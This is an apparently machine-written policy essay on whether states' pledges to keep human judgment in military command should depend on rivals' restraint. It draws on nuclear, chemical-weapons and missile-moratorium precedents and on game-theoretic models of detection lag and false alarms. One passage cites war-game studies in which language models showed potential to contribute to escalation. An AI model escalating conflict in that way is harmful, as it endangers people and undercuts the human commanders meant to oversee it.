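# Conditional and Unconditional Pledges to Keep Human Judgment in Military Command

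## Human judgment in military command and the pressure to give it up

Armed forces have long relied on machines to carry out decisions about force. They now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make those decisions. Software sorts camera and radar feeds, picks out possible targets and proposes what to strike. Many governments have responded by publicly promising that people will stay in charge. A state can make that promise unconditionally, or only for as long as its rivals show the same restraint. States have faced much the same choice over poison gas, landmines and nuclear tests.

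Human judgment in command means that a person, not an AI system, decides to use force or direct a campaign, and has the time and information to decide otherwise. Delegation means letting an AI system make such a decision, either formally or because people approve its advice as a matter of course.

### Three levels of decision

Soldiers and scholars usually divide war into tactical, operational and strategic levels. Pledges about AI divide it slightly differently, because governments treat nuclear weapons separately from everything else.

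At the lowest level, a platoon leader, a drone pilot or a ship's crew decides to fire at a particular person, vehicle or incoming missile, often within seconds. Above that, a commander and staff direct an operation or a campaign, choosing where to attack, in what order and with what forces, and when to widen the fighting or break it off. One such decision can settle hundreds of later decisions to fire. The highest level is the use of nuclear weapons, which in the United States only the President can order.

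AI is already in use at the first two levels and is at least a possibility at the third. Drones in Ukraine routinely use automatic target recognition, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Ukrainian forces also use Delta, software that merges reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians into one picture of the battlefield. A commander still decides whether to strike, but CSIS expects this kind of software eventually to make decisions at every stage from detecting a target to attacking it. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) lists early warning, targeting and decision support as the main existing or potential uses of AI in nuclear forces.

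### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of the human role use the term "loop" for the sequence from finding a target to striking it. A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot strike until that person has selected the target and authorised the attack. A person on the loop supervises the system and can stop it, but the system does not need permission to attack. People are out of the loop if the system selects and attacks targets and nobody can intervene. The definition of "in the loop" follows wording that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012, according to *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet from the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group.

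Militaries already let some weapons fire under human supervision but without prior permission, where attacks come too fast for a person to approve the response. The US Department of Defense's policy on such weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), exempts supervised systems from special senior review if they defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack and fire only at objects, not people. Commentators often fail to distinguish between the categories, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticises this as a source of dangerous oversights.

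Even when the terms are clear, having a human in the loop is only a fact about procedure. Suppose that planning software sends a commander sixty proposed strikes in an hour, each with a confidence score. The commander has one minute for each, cannot see the raw sensor data, and must explain every refusal to a superior. If the commander approves all sixty, a person has authorised every strike, and the government can truthfully report that it kept a human in the loop. But the software chose the targets, and the same sixty strikes would have followed if it had been set to approve its own proposals.

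Human judgment in military command is real, rather than nominal, only if the commander has time to think, some information that did not come through the machine, and the practical freedom to refuse.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised fire on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The episode shows how much an approver depends on the information provided, and how little basis there is for doubt when every input agrees. No AI system was involved, so it is not evidence of how often officers approve machine advice without scrutiny. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions between the feeds, but still wants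 a person to make the decision.

In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system, Oko, malfunctioned and falsely reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm, partly because the screen showed only a handful of missiles and he expected a real first strike to involve many more. Officers may find it harder to check current AI in this way because, as Su and colleagues note, it is difficult to trace how a model reached its conclusion.

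### What the existing pledges cover

Governments have been most explicit about nuclear weapons. In May 2026 the United States submitted a national report to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear arms. According to the Arms Control Association, the report commits the United States to "retain – in all cases – a human 'in the loop'" in informing and executing the President's decisions "to initiate or terminate nuclear weapons employment". According to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), the other nuclear powers that the treaty recognises have issued similar statements, as have India and Pakistan, and 75 states without nuclear weapons have also called for human control.

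Because the American pledge includes the word "informing", it covers the advice that reaches the President as well as the launch order, but how far it extends is unclear. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to apply the principle. An analyst who forwarded a machine's warning without examining it would arguably satisfy the wording.

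For the engagement of a target, the best-known American text is Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to build weapons with autonomous functions so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is a looser standard than a human in the loop. The directive does not ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own; it sends most of them to three senior officials for approval, once before development and again before fielding. The word "appropriate" also fixes no minimum, so the required level can vary with the weapon and the setting. (In June 2026 the President ordered an update of the directive.)

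At the middle level of command, Directive 3000.09 on a plain reading leaves out software that drafts a campaign plan or divides forces between fronts, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. CSIS finds that people still read the directive as applying to drones and munitions, and wants its definition of an autonomous weapon extended to software that selects targets and directs the force. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive reproduces, come closer to covering such software. They call on personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in using AI capabilities and to remain responsible for them, but an officer can be responsible for a plan without having made any of the choices in it.

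The same is true of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets current US policy on AI in national security. It refers to safeguarding the chain of command, which it defines as a succession of individuals, and it keeps commanders accountable. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, point out that this accountability is within the military, not to outside regulators. The memorandum never commits the government to having a commander rather than an AI system direct an operation.

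Chinese and Russian statements leave a similar gap. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 calls for people to bear ultimate responsibility and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control. Russia told the United Nations in December 2024 that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for the decision to use force. This wording is broad enough to cover a campaign commander, but in the same document Russia opposed writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

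Almost no pledge specifically covers the level of command at which a single decision shapes the most violence short of nuclear war. Routine approval would also be hardest to notice at this level, because many people work on a campaign plan and no one person presses a button. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the related point that AI's military consequences come through organisations more than through the abilities of any one model.

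### The competitive pressure

The argument that states will give up human judgment, even if they would prefer to keep it, starts with speed. If one side's software can produce a workable plan in minutes and the other side's staff needs hours to read, question and approve one, the slower side will keep responding to a situation that has already changed. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a study from the Center for a New American Security, reports that some Chinese scholars call the point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to control a battlefield "singularity", and that some Americans write of "hyperwar".

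Another pressure is the fear that a rival will delegate decisions to machines first. Robert Work, when he was US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines could "make decisions faster, even if they're bad". A government can feel this pressure even if the rival has delegated nothing, as long as it believes the rival has or soon will. That belief is hard to check because satellites can count missile silos but cannot show whether an officer reads a machine's recommendation before approving it.

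Claims about rivals can go beyond the evidence. The White House memorandum describes competitors as using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but gives no examples. CSIS urges the United States to experiment with autonomy, arguing that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Earlier in the same paper, CSIS states that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and that Russia has come closest.

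Finally, a government may come to doubt its own promise. If it expects restraint to make it lose a war, it has reason to suspect that it will abandon restraint when war comes. Its planners may then start preparing to do so. If rivals learn of this, they will trust the promise less and speed up their own preparations, which confirms the first government's fears. CNAS describes a similar self-fulfilling prophecy in testing, where states rush unproven systems into service because they expect others to do so, and notes that such pressures have historically been highest just before and during wars.

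The pressure may be weaker than this suggests. CNAS itself judged talk of an AI arms race overblown, partly because military spending on AI was still modest. That reason is much weaker now, since the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion. Perry World House gives a better reason, arguing that the pressure depends on how quickly militaries can absorb AI, not how quickly AI improves. On this view, absorption is slow enough that agreements made now would have years to work.

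The argument also assumes that a fast decision is good enough to be worth having. A state gains nothing from speed if its software turns a skirmish into a war it did not want. In 2021 CNAS wrote that no AI system understood an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". Today's language models can act on such an order, which removes one practical reason for keeping the decision with people. It is much less certain that they would weigh the order as a careful commander does, and Su and colleagues cite several studies and war games in which such models showed a potential to contribute to escalation.

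The pressure is therefore probably uneven. It should be strongest where seconds matter and a mistake is survivable, as in shooting down missiles, and weakest for nuclear use, where an error could be irreparable. That may be why governments have found it relatively easy to disavow letting an algorithm launch nuclear weapons. Campaign command lies somewhere in between, since speed brings real advantages there and hardly any pledges limit the pressure to give up human judgment.

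### What sort of promise this is

A unilateral political pledge is a government's announcement of how it will behave. It needs no other state's agreement and ordinarily creates no legal obligation. The government can withdraw it with another announcement, though doing so does some damage to its reputation. At the 2026 NPT conference, for example, the United States cited its unilateral moratorium on producing fissile material for nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* classes unilateral and cooperative measures to reduce nuclear risk as less formal than arms control. Statements on human control of nuclear weapons are also political, since Perry World House observes that governments have not yet formally committed to renounce AI launch decisions.

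A treaty is binding under international law on the states that consent to it. Each party can hold the others to an agreed text, which usually sets out how a party can withdraw. Treaties can still lapse. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

Domestic law binds a government's own agencies until the legislature changes it, and a foreign rival cannot enforce it. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI use "should not compromise" the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to execute the President's nuclear decisions. Directive 3000.09 ranks below a statute because the Pentagon can reissue it without a vote in Congress. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved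 a draft that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law.

None of these legal forms settles whether a state's promise to keep people in command should depend on its rivals doing the same. The American nuclear pledge applies "in all cases", with no exception for what others do. But a few weeks after making it, the same administration cited its competitors' conduct as a reason to adopt military AI faster.

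## What makes a pledge conditional

An unconditional pledge is a promise of restraint that does not depend on what rivals promise or do. A conditional pledge begins, continues or ends according to a stated event, usually something a rival does. The two can be hard to tell apart. In 1991 an American president used the word "unconditionally" for a promise that would begin only when a treaty took effect. A promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons fits either description, depending on how one describes what is being given up.

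### The elements of a pledge

A complete conditional pledge specifies seven things: what act the pledging state gives up, which states benefit, what event releases the pledging state from its promise (the trigger), what evidence is needed to show that the trigger has occurred, who decides whether it has, what the pledging state may then do, and how restraint is restored afterwards. Real pledges rarely specify all seven.

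The American law on nuclear testing shows how much a short text can leave out. Under the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons*, the United States may conduct no underground test after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". The notes in the U.S. Code trace this wording to a spending act for fiscal year 1993. The prohibited act is clear, and the trigger seems clear too, though it covers a test by any foreign state, rival or not. But the provision does not specify how sure the United States must be that a test took place, or which official decides. Nor does it require a proportionate response, so a single small foreign test would lift the ban on any number of American ones. It also includes no means of restoring the ban, so Congress would have to pass a new one.

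Britain's two reservations to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, the treaty against using poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war, show why it matters to distinguish which states a pledge covers from what releases a state from it. Hansard (1955), the record of the British Parliament, reproduces both. One bound Britain only towards states that had joined the protocol, so a state could fall outside the British promise without having done anything wrong. The other released Britain towards any enemy whose forces, "or the armed forces of whose allies", broke the rules, so an enemy that had kept the rules could lose its protection through the conduct of an ally.

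A pledge can have little effect if it applies only toward certain states. The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) points out that the protocol did not restrain a belligerent fighting a colony or an insurgent group. A pledge on AI that applied only between the states that had made it would have the same gap, and many of the wars in which armies now use AI targeting software could be against armed groups that have not made the pledge.

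### One pledge in two versions

None of the national statements on nuclear weapons that the Arms Control Association has collected contains a stated condition, so one has to invent a conditional version for comparison. Suppose a state promises to keep human judgment in command of both strikes and campaigns. It could promise this whatever its rivals do, or add a clause that lets it match a rival:

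| Element | Unconditional version | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| Act given up | Delegating any decision to use force or direct a campaign, including through routine approval | The same |
| States covered | Every opponent, including armed groups | The same |
| Trigger | None | A named rival lets an AI system direct its campaigns |
| Evidence required | None | Two independent intelligence findings, shown to the legislature |
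| Who decides | No decision needed | The head of government, in writing |
| What is then permitted | Nothing new | Delegating campaign decisions in a war with that rival, but no nuclear decisions |
| How restraint returns | It does not lapse | Delegation ends within a year of the rival's restoring human judgment |

The act and the states covered are the same in conditional and unconditional pledges. The other five elements matter only in the conditional version, and each gives the two governments something to dispute. A drafter can shorten the text by leaving out some of these elements, as Congress did with nuclear tests, but someone then has to settle the missing points during a crisis.

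For AI, the evidence is the hardest element to write. Delegation through routine approval leaves no order behind, and nobody could name the day it began. Even the rival's own government might not know. A drafter could pick a more visible trigger, such as the rival fielding campaign-planning software. But a military can field such software while its commanders still think for themselves, so the clause would release the state too early. The economist Thomas Schelling described the general problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), where he wrote that some desirable agreements are impossible because nobody can define them in terms that an observer could check.

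An unconditional pledge removes only part of this difficulty. The state does not have to prove anything about its rivals before it knows how to behave, but its rivals will still want to know whether it is keeping its word, and they will find that just as hard to establish.

Restraint may also be harder to restore in command than with most weapons. An army can stop using gas and go back to fighting without it, but after some years of letting software run its campaigns, it may have cut its planning staffs and promoted officers who have never drawn up a plan. It could not then comply with a clause requiring it to return to human judgment within a year.

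### Five kinds of condition

A *retaliation clause* permits the forbidden act only in response to a rival doing it. Britain's reservation to the Geneva Protocol is an example, but its wording was broader than retaliation suggests. If an enemy broke the Protocol, Britain was no longer bound towards that enemy at all, so its reply was not limited to the same scale.

A *parity clause* ends a state's restraint once a rival has adopted the capability, even if the rival has not used it, so that the state does not fall behind. In 2019, after the United States withdrew from the treaty banning ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, Russia announced a moratorium of this kind. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) reports that President Putin promised not to deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. The United States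 and its NATO allies rejected the offer almost at once because they held that Russia had already deployed a banned missile. In October 2020 Putin proposed mutual inspections, which would have provided some of the missing evidence about deployments, but the promise itself left Moscow to judge when its condition had been met.

Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025, citing American plans for other regions and the American army's Typhon launcher, which had gone to the Philippines and Australia for exercises. The ministry's statement, quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *Russia abandons moratorium on deployment of short, intermediate-range missiles*, argued that the situation was "developing towards the actual deployment" of American missiles in Europe and the Asia-Pacific. It did not claim that the United States had completed a deployment in each region. Russia had originally promised not to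 deploy its missiles in a region unless American missiles were in place there. Even if its worry was reasonable, Russia changed that condition when it dropped the promise everywhere at once, partly because of deployments it expected.

Retaliation and parity clauses both refer to a rival's conduct, but governments adopt them for different reasons. A retaliation clause is meant to deter or punish an attack, and the reason for breaking restraint should end with the war. Governments adopt parity clauses because they fear being weaker than a rival, and that fear can last as long as the rival keeps the capability. Robert Work was asking about parity when he raised the possibility of competitors whose machines decide faster.

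Under another kind of condition, the state's restraint begins only when a treaty takes effect or a rival signs. It is rarely hard to tell whether the condition has been met, because signatures and ratifications are public and dated. The drawback is that the state has promised no restraint in the meantime, and other states can prolong the wait by not signing.

A state can also make its restraint depend on its own circumstances, for instance by giving up a weapon only when it has found a substitute. For AI, it might promise to keep people in command until software had passed a specified test of judgment. The state has some control over when such a condition is met, since it decides how hard to look for the substitute or how difficult to make the test, but no rival can trigger it.

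Finally, a pledge may have an *expiry date*. New START, for example, lapsed without either side having to allege a breach. A pledge with only a date or a self-imposed test is conditional in the broad sense, but nothing rivals do can release the state from it while it lasts, so in that respect it works like an unconditional one. Rivals' conduct may still matter a good deal when the government decides whether to renew the pledge.

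### What "unconditional" does not settle

A government may still be able to revoke an unconditional pledge. China promised in 1964 never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, and its former disarmament ambassador Sha Zukang has argued that China should review that policy, as the South China Morning Post's *China backs no first use nuclear policy* reports. Beijing would have to announce a change. A pledge with a trigger can lapse without that step. Under the American nuclear testing law, for example, a foreign nuclear test lifts the ban without a vote.

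Withdrawal clauses are close to the boundary between conditional and unconditional pledges. *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) proposes a treaty among the five recognised nuclear powers that would last indefinitely and allow no reservations. A party could still leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. It seems better to treat this clause as a rule about revocation than as a trigger, because it names no particular event and the party has to choose to leave. A determined government could still use it much as Russia used its parity clause.

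Whether a pledge is legally binding is a separate question. The International Law Commission (2006), a United Nations body of legal experts, concluded that a state's unilateral declaration can create a legal obligation if someone with the authority to bind the state makes it publicly, in clear and specific terms, and in a way that shows the state intends to be bound. In 1974 French leaders said in several statements, including a letter, a press conference and a speech at the United Nations, that France would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. In the leading case on the question, the International Court of Justice held that these statements, taken together, bound France. The permanent members of the Security Council gave assurances in April 1995, but states without nuclear weapons doubted that these were binding, and the Commission thought the content of the statements proved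 them right.

The Commission also calls for reading unclear undertakings narrowly, so a phrase such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" would give a court very little to enforce. The American nuclear pledge is more specific, though still loosely defined. A state may revoke even a binding declaration, as long as it does not do so arbitrarily.

An unconditional pledge can also be narrow. In addition to its no-first-use pledge, China "unconditionally" pledges not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states without them, which excludes every nuclear-armed rival. The American pledge to keep a human in the loop covers only nuclear weapons.

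Calling a pledge unconditional also doesn't show that it involves any sacrifice. A government can unconditionally renounce something it never wanted, such as, perhaps, letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. For Schelling, moves that involve a visible sacrifice or reduce a player's later choices are evidence of intentions in a way that talk is not. A state that kept and paid for large human planning staffs would give its rivals more evidence of its intentions than one that added "in all circumstances" to a press release.

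### Three hard cases

In May 1991, while the Chemical Weapons Convention was still being negotiated, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would give up using chemical weapons "for any reason, including retaliation, against any state". *Statement on Chemical Weapons* (Bush, 1991) made the pledge effective only when the convention entered into force. It also "unconditionally" committed the country to destroying its stocks within ten years of the convention's entry into force.

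Bush's pledge was conditional until the treaty took effect and unconditional afterwards. The unconditional stage went further than Britain's old reservations because it covered states that stayed outside the convention and ruled out retaliation in kind. Bush proposed answering violations with sanctions instead. Neither label fits the whole pledge, because other countries' decisions determined when it took effect, but a gas attack after that would not have released the United States from it.

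No-first-use pledges are harder to classify. China's original statement promised restraint "at any time and under any circumstances" (Chinese Government, 1964). The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev made a similar promise to the United Nations in 1982, effective immediately, although NATO's doctrine allowed first use. He hoped for reciprocal steps but did not require them. But he added in *Message from L.I. Brezhnev* (1982) that Soviet policy would "take into account how the other nuclear Powers act". He named no action that would end the promise, but the remark reads like a reminder that what other states did might end it.

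A no-first-use pledge can correctly be called conditional or unconditional, depending on which act the state is said to give up. A state that has promised never to use nuclear weapons first may still use them to answer a rival's nuclear attack. If the act given up is *first* use, the promise is unconditional, because nothing the rival does permits the state to go first. If the act given up is *any* use, the same promise is conditional, because it allows retaliation. The Geneva Protocol raises the same issue, but it began as a ban on use. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* describes the treaty's contractual character and the reservations to it as having turned that ban into a no-first-use agreement.

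A pledge can be conditional on rivals making the same pledge or on how rivals act. The no-first-use pledges of China and the Soviet Union were unconditional in the first sense, because they did not require rivals to make the same promise. They were conditional in the second sense, because they allowed each country to use nuclear weapons if a rival used them first.

Small changes in wording can change a pledge's conditions. The Indian Prime Minister's Office (2003) set out a posture of no first use, under which India would use nuclear weapons "only" in retaliation for a nuclear attack. It also kept the option of nuclear retaliation for a major biological or chemical attack, which the Carnegie Endowment (2016) describes as an addition to the 1999 draft doctrine. The exception is a condition because an enemy's conduct would release India from its pledge, though the enemy would have used biological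 or chemical weapons rather than nuclear ones. India could then be the first to use nuclear weapons in a war, so the label "no first use" overstates the policy's restraint.

In a "sole purpose" declaration, a state says that it keeps nuclear weapons only to deter or answer nuclear attack. This raises a similar difficulty, because it explains why the state has the weapons without necessarily ruling out a particular use. Narang and Panda (2021) stress in *Sole Purpose Is Not No First Use* that America's allies pay close attention to such wording because their survival may depend on an American promise to use nuclear weapons in their defence.

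The nuclear formula does not fit AI well. A state might promise not to be the first to delegate campaign decisions to AI, but a rival that delegates them has not attacked anyone, and a state that then does the same is catching up rather than retaliating. A pledge of "no first delegation" would therefore contain a parity clause, which would raise all the problems of evidence that Russia's missile moratorium did, and more.

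Pledges of human control are hard to classify because they may have unwritten conditions. Britain promised in 2022 to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". That wording rules out Britain's own use of AI as an excuse for giving up human control, but it does not mention a rival's use of AI. The American phrase "in all cases" does not mention rivals either, though on its face it covers a war against an enemy that has delegated this control to AI.

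The political scientist Robert Keohane distinguished specific from diffuse reciprocity in *Reciprocity in international relations* (International Organization, 1986), and the distinction helps to describe what an unwritten condition might be. Specific reciprocity is an exchange of things of equal value between particular partners. In diffuse reciprocity, the equivalence is looser, a state may regard its partners as a group, and a sense of obligation matters more. Keohane adds that diffuse cooperation depends on whether the group continues to function rather than on how any particular member behaves.

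Retaliation and parity clauses put specific reciprocity in writing. The human-control statements look more like diffuse reciprocity. Britain encouraged other nuclear powers to make similar commitments but did not make its own depend on them, and Pakistan has urged all of them to endorse the principle. If these governments have an unstated condition in mind, it is probably something like "as long as most of us keep to this". Such a pledge might survive one state's defection, but a general drift towards delegation could end it. The weakness is that nobody can tell in advance how much drift that would take.

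International law offers modest support for an implied condition. The International Law Commission accepts that a fundamental change of circumstances can justify ending a binding declaration, within strict limits. A government could argue that a rival's delegation was such a change, but the argument would be weak if that delegation was already foreseeable when the government made the pledge. The legal test does not apply to a purely political pledge, so the government can decide later what condition was implied.

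### Commitments, threats and promises

Schelling's distinction between commitments and threats helps show what the conditional form adds. A commitment fixes what a player will do, whatever happens. A player who makes a threat declares how they will react, though they would plainly prefer not to react that way when the time came. If the player would have good reason to respond that way anyway, Schelling suggests calling the declaration a warning.

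A parity clause, under which a government would match a rival's use of AI commanders, can be either a notice or a threat. A government that believes AI commanders win wars would match its rival even without the clause, so it is only giving notice. A government that thinks they are dangerous is threatening to do something it expects to regret, so the rival has some reason to doubt that it will follow through. The rival may therefore read the same clause differently depending on what it thinks the government wants.

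Schelling proposes defining a promise as a commitment that the other side can enforce or release. Most unilateral pledges don't meet this definition, because a rival cannot hold the state to them. Schelling also regards threats and promises as two aspects of one tactic. To make spies come forward, for example, the police must both threaten relentless pursuit and promise immunity to those who do. A conditional pledge likewise combines a promise of restraint if the rival shows restraint with a threat to end it otherwise.

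He uses two small games to show when an unconditional promise is enough. In the first, each player gets 1 if both hold back and 0 if neither does, but a player who holds back alone loses 1 while the other gains 2. An unconditional promise is useless there, because the other player does best by taking advantage of it. The players can instead both make promises or, if they move in turn, the second can promise to hold back on condition that the first has done so. In the second game, one player has no temptation to cheat. That player gets 1 if both cooperate, gets 0 by staying out, and loses 1 if the partner cheats. An unconditional promise from the partner removes that risk, and both gain.

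Schelling gives a military example of the second situation. A country about to acquire an overwhelming surprise-attack weapon may have reason to renounce it, if it can do so believably, because a frightened enemy might otherwise strike while it still could. A government that would hand campaign decisions to machines only because it expected its rival to do so is like that enemy, and a believable unconditional pledge from its rival could reassure it. But a government that expected faster decisions to win the war would want to delegate whatever its rival promised, and the same pledge would give it a chance to gain an advantage.

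## When the threat to match a rival holds it back

The usual argument for a conditional pledge is that it can restrain even a government that expects machine commanders to win its wars, because it removes most of what that government hopes to gain. If one state will delegate command to software as soon as its rival does, the rival gains only a short advantage by delegating first, followed by a long period in which software runs both sides' campaigns. The rival may then prefer to keep humans in command.

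Scholars of international relations have long relied on this argument, because no authority above states can enforce promises between them. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) sets out a version that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous, in which reciprocity ties a state's actions today to the benefits it can expect later. The law of war has worked similarly. *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009) traces the existing law to rules that depended on reciprocity, and identifies two parts to the principle. One limits a rule to wars between parties that have accepted it, and the other lets a party stop observing a rule that its enemy has broken. Britain's two reservations to the Geneva Protocol match these two parts.

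A threat to match a rival holds the rival back only if the rival would dislike the result and expects the other government to carry out the threat. Both conditions depend on how each government ranks the possible outcomes.

### Four rankings of the same outcomes

Suppose states A and B must each keep human command or delegate. The tables below give A's payoff first and B's second. They use the same four numbers, 5, 3, 1 and 0, and differ only in which outcome gets which number.

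In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each state's best outcome is to be the only one that delegates, and its worst is to be the only one that doesn't.

| | B keeps human command | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human command | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A delegates | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains by delegating. It gets 5 rather than 3 if B holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if B delegates. B is in the same position, so both delegate and get 1 each when both could have had 3. A's threat to match is believable because A would want to delegate once B had done so, and matching would cut B's payoff from 5 to 1. The threat can therefore deter B, but only if the two states expect to keep dealing with each other, because B has no later payoffs to lose if they choose only once.

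The *stag hunt* is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all hold their positions, while any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Here both governments would most like to keep people in command, and each would delegate only out of fear that the other was doing so.

| | B keeps human command | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human command | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A delegates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

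A's best choice now depends on what it expects B to do. If p is the probability that B keeps human command, A expects 5p from doing the same and 3p + (1 − p) from delegating, so it should keep human command whenever p is at least one third. A threat to match adds little, because B already doesn't want to be the only one delegating. The threat could even do harm if B took it as a sign that A was preparing to delegate. Reassurance, such as a believable unconditional pledge, is more useful because it would make B think A is more likely to keep human command.

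In *chicken*, two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In the military equivalent, the worst outcome for either state would be for both to delegate command to machines, worse even than being the only one that doesn't.

| | B keeps human command | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human command | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A delegates | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Once B has delegated, A gets 1 by holding back and 0 by matching. B can work this out, so it has reason to doubt A's threat. Repeating the game does not necessarily help. Oye points out that in repeated chicken a driver may refuse to swerve now to make the other swerve in future, although a believable policy of reciprocity could offset this.

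Finally, delegation might harm whichever state does it. For example, the software might fail to account for the political aims of a war, or make worse mistakes than a commander would. Oye calls games of this kind *harmony*.

| | B keeps human command | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human command | 5, 5 | 3, 1 |
| A delegates | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

A should now keep human command whatever B does. A parity clause would be pointless because it would only allow A to hurt itself, and it could be dangerous if a frightened government used it.

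A state with much better software than its rivals might also prefer that everyone delegate rather than nobody, and neither form of pledge can change that. Oye calls this *deadlock* and advises analysts who see conflict to consider whether the two sides had any common interest to begin with.

It is hard to know which payoff table fits two real governments, and each may have a different one. A could be in a stag hunt, holding back as long as it feels safe, while B sees a prisoner's dilemma and is waiting for its chance. The game probably also varies with the level of command. Launching nuclear weapons looks most like harmony or chicken. For campaigns, where speed is an advantage, the prisoner's dilemma is at least plausible, and that is the game in which a threat to match should help most. Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* that even in a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation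 becomes more likely when a side gains little by exploiting its rival and loses little by being exploited.

### How soon a breach comes to light

Axelrod tested reciprocity by inviting game theorists to submit computer programs that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Each program had immediate and certain information about its opponent's moves. Governments usually learn what a rival has done later and with less certainty, and the delay matters a good deal.

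Let d be the discount factor, the weight a government gives to a payoff one period from now compared with the same payoff today. It lies between 0 and 1, and a patient government has a high d. Let k be the number of periods before A detects B's cheating and answers it by delegating permanently. If B keeps its promise, it gets 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. If it cheats, it gets 5 for k periods and 1 in every period after that. Restraint is at least as good for B if

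3/(1 − d) ≥ 5(1 − d^k)/(1 − d) + d^k/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k, so the condition is

d^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

If A answers after one period, B needs a discount factor of only 0.50. After five periods it needs 0.87, and after ten, 0.93.

For example, if each period is a year, B's leaders might see a one-in-ten chance of losing office in each period. If they care nothing for what happens after that, their discount factor can't be above 0.90. The threat would restrain them if A needed five years to discover the breach, but not if A needed ten.

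Nobody knows the value of k for delegation, but there are reasons to think it would be long. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with the treaty on ground-launched missiles. The treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI. Research into the inner workings of neural networks is not yet mature enough to produce evidence that experts would generally accept, and routine approval would not show up in the software anyway.

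The calculation also assumes that the game stays the same from one period to the next. Oye considers this condition restrictive, and gives surprise attack as an example of a choice that changes all the later ones. If B used its head start to win a war, A's threat to catch up afterwards would be worth very little. The threat therefore suits a long peacetime competition better than the first weeks of a war.

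### False alarms

A government can also wrongly believe that its rival has cheated. Suppose A has a 5 percent chance of making this mistake in each period, and a single alarm permanently ends its pledge. Even if B never cheats, the pledge will last 20 periods on average (1/0.05), with about a 36 percent chance of surviving all 20. If both states monitor each other with the same error rate, the average falls to about ten periods.

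False alarms also weaken the deterrent while the pledge is still in force, because B has less reason to protect an arrangement that will probably collapse anyway. If e is the chance of a false alarm in each period, and alarms come at that rate until A discovers real cheating, the earlier condition becomes (d(1 − e))^k ≥ 0.5. With e at 5 percent, a lag of five periods requires a discount factor of 0.92 rather than 0.87, and a lag of ten requires 0.98 rather than 0.93. With a lag of 14 periods or more, no discount factor is high enough, because a false alarm will more likely than not have ended the pledge before A could discover any real cheating.

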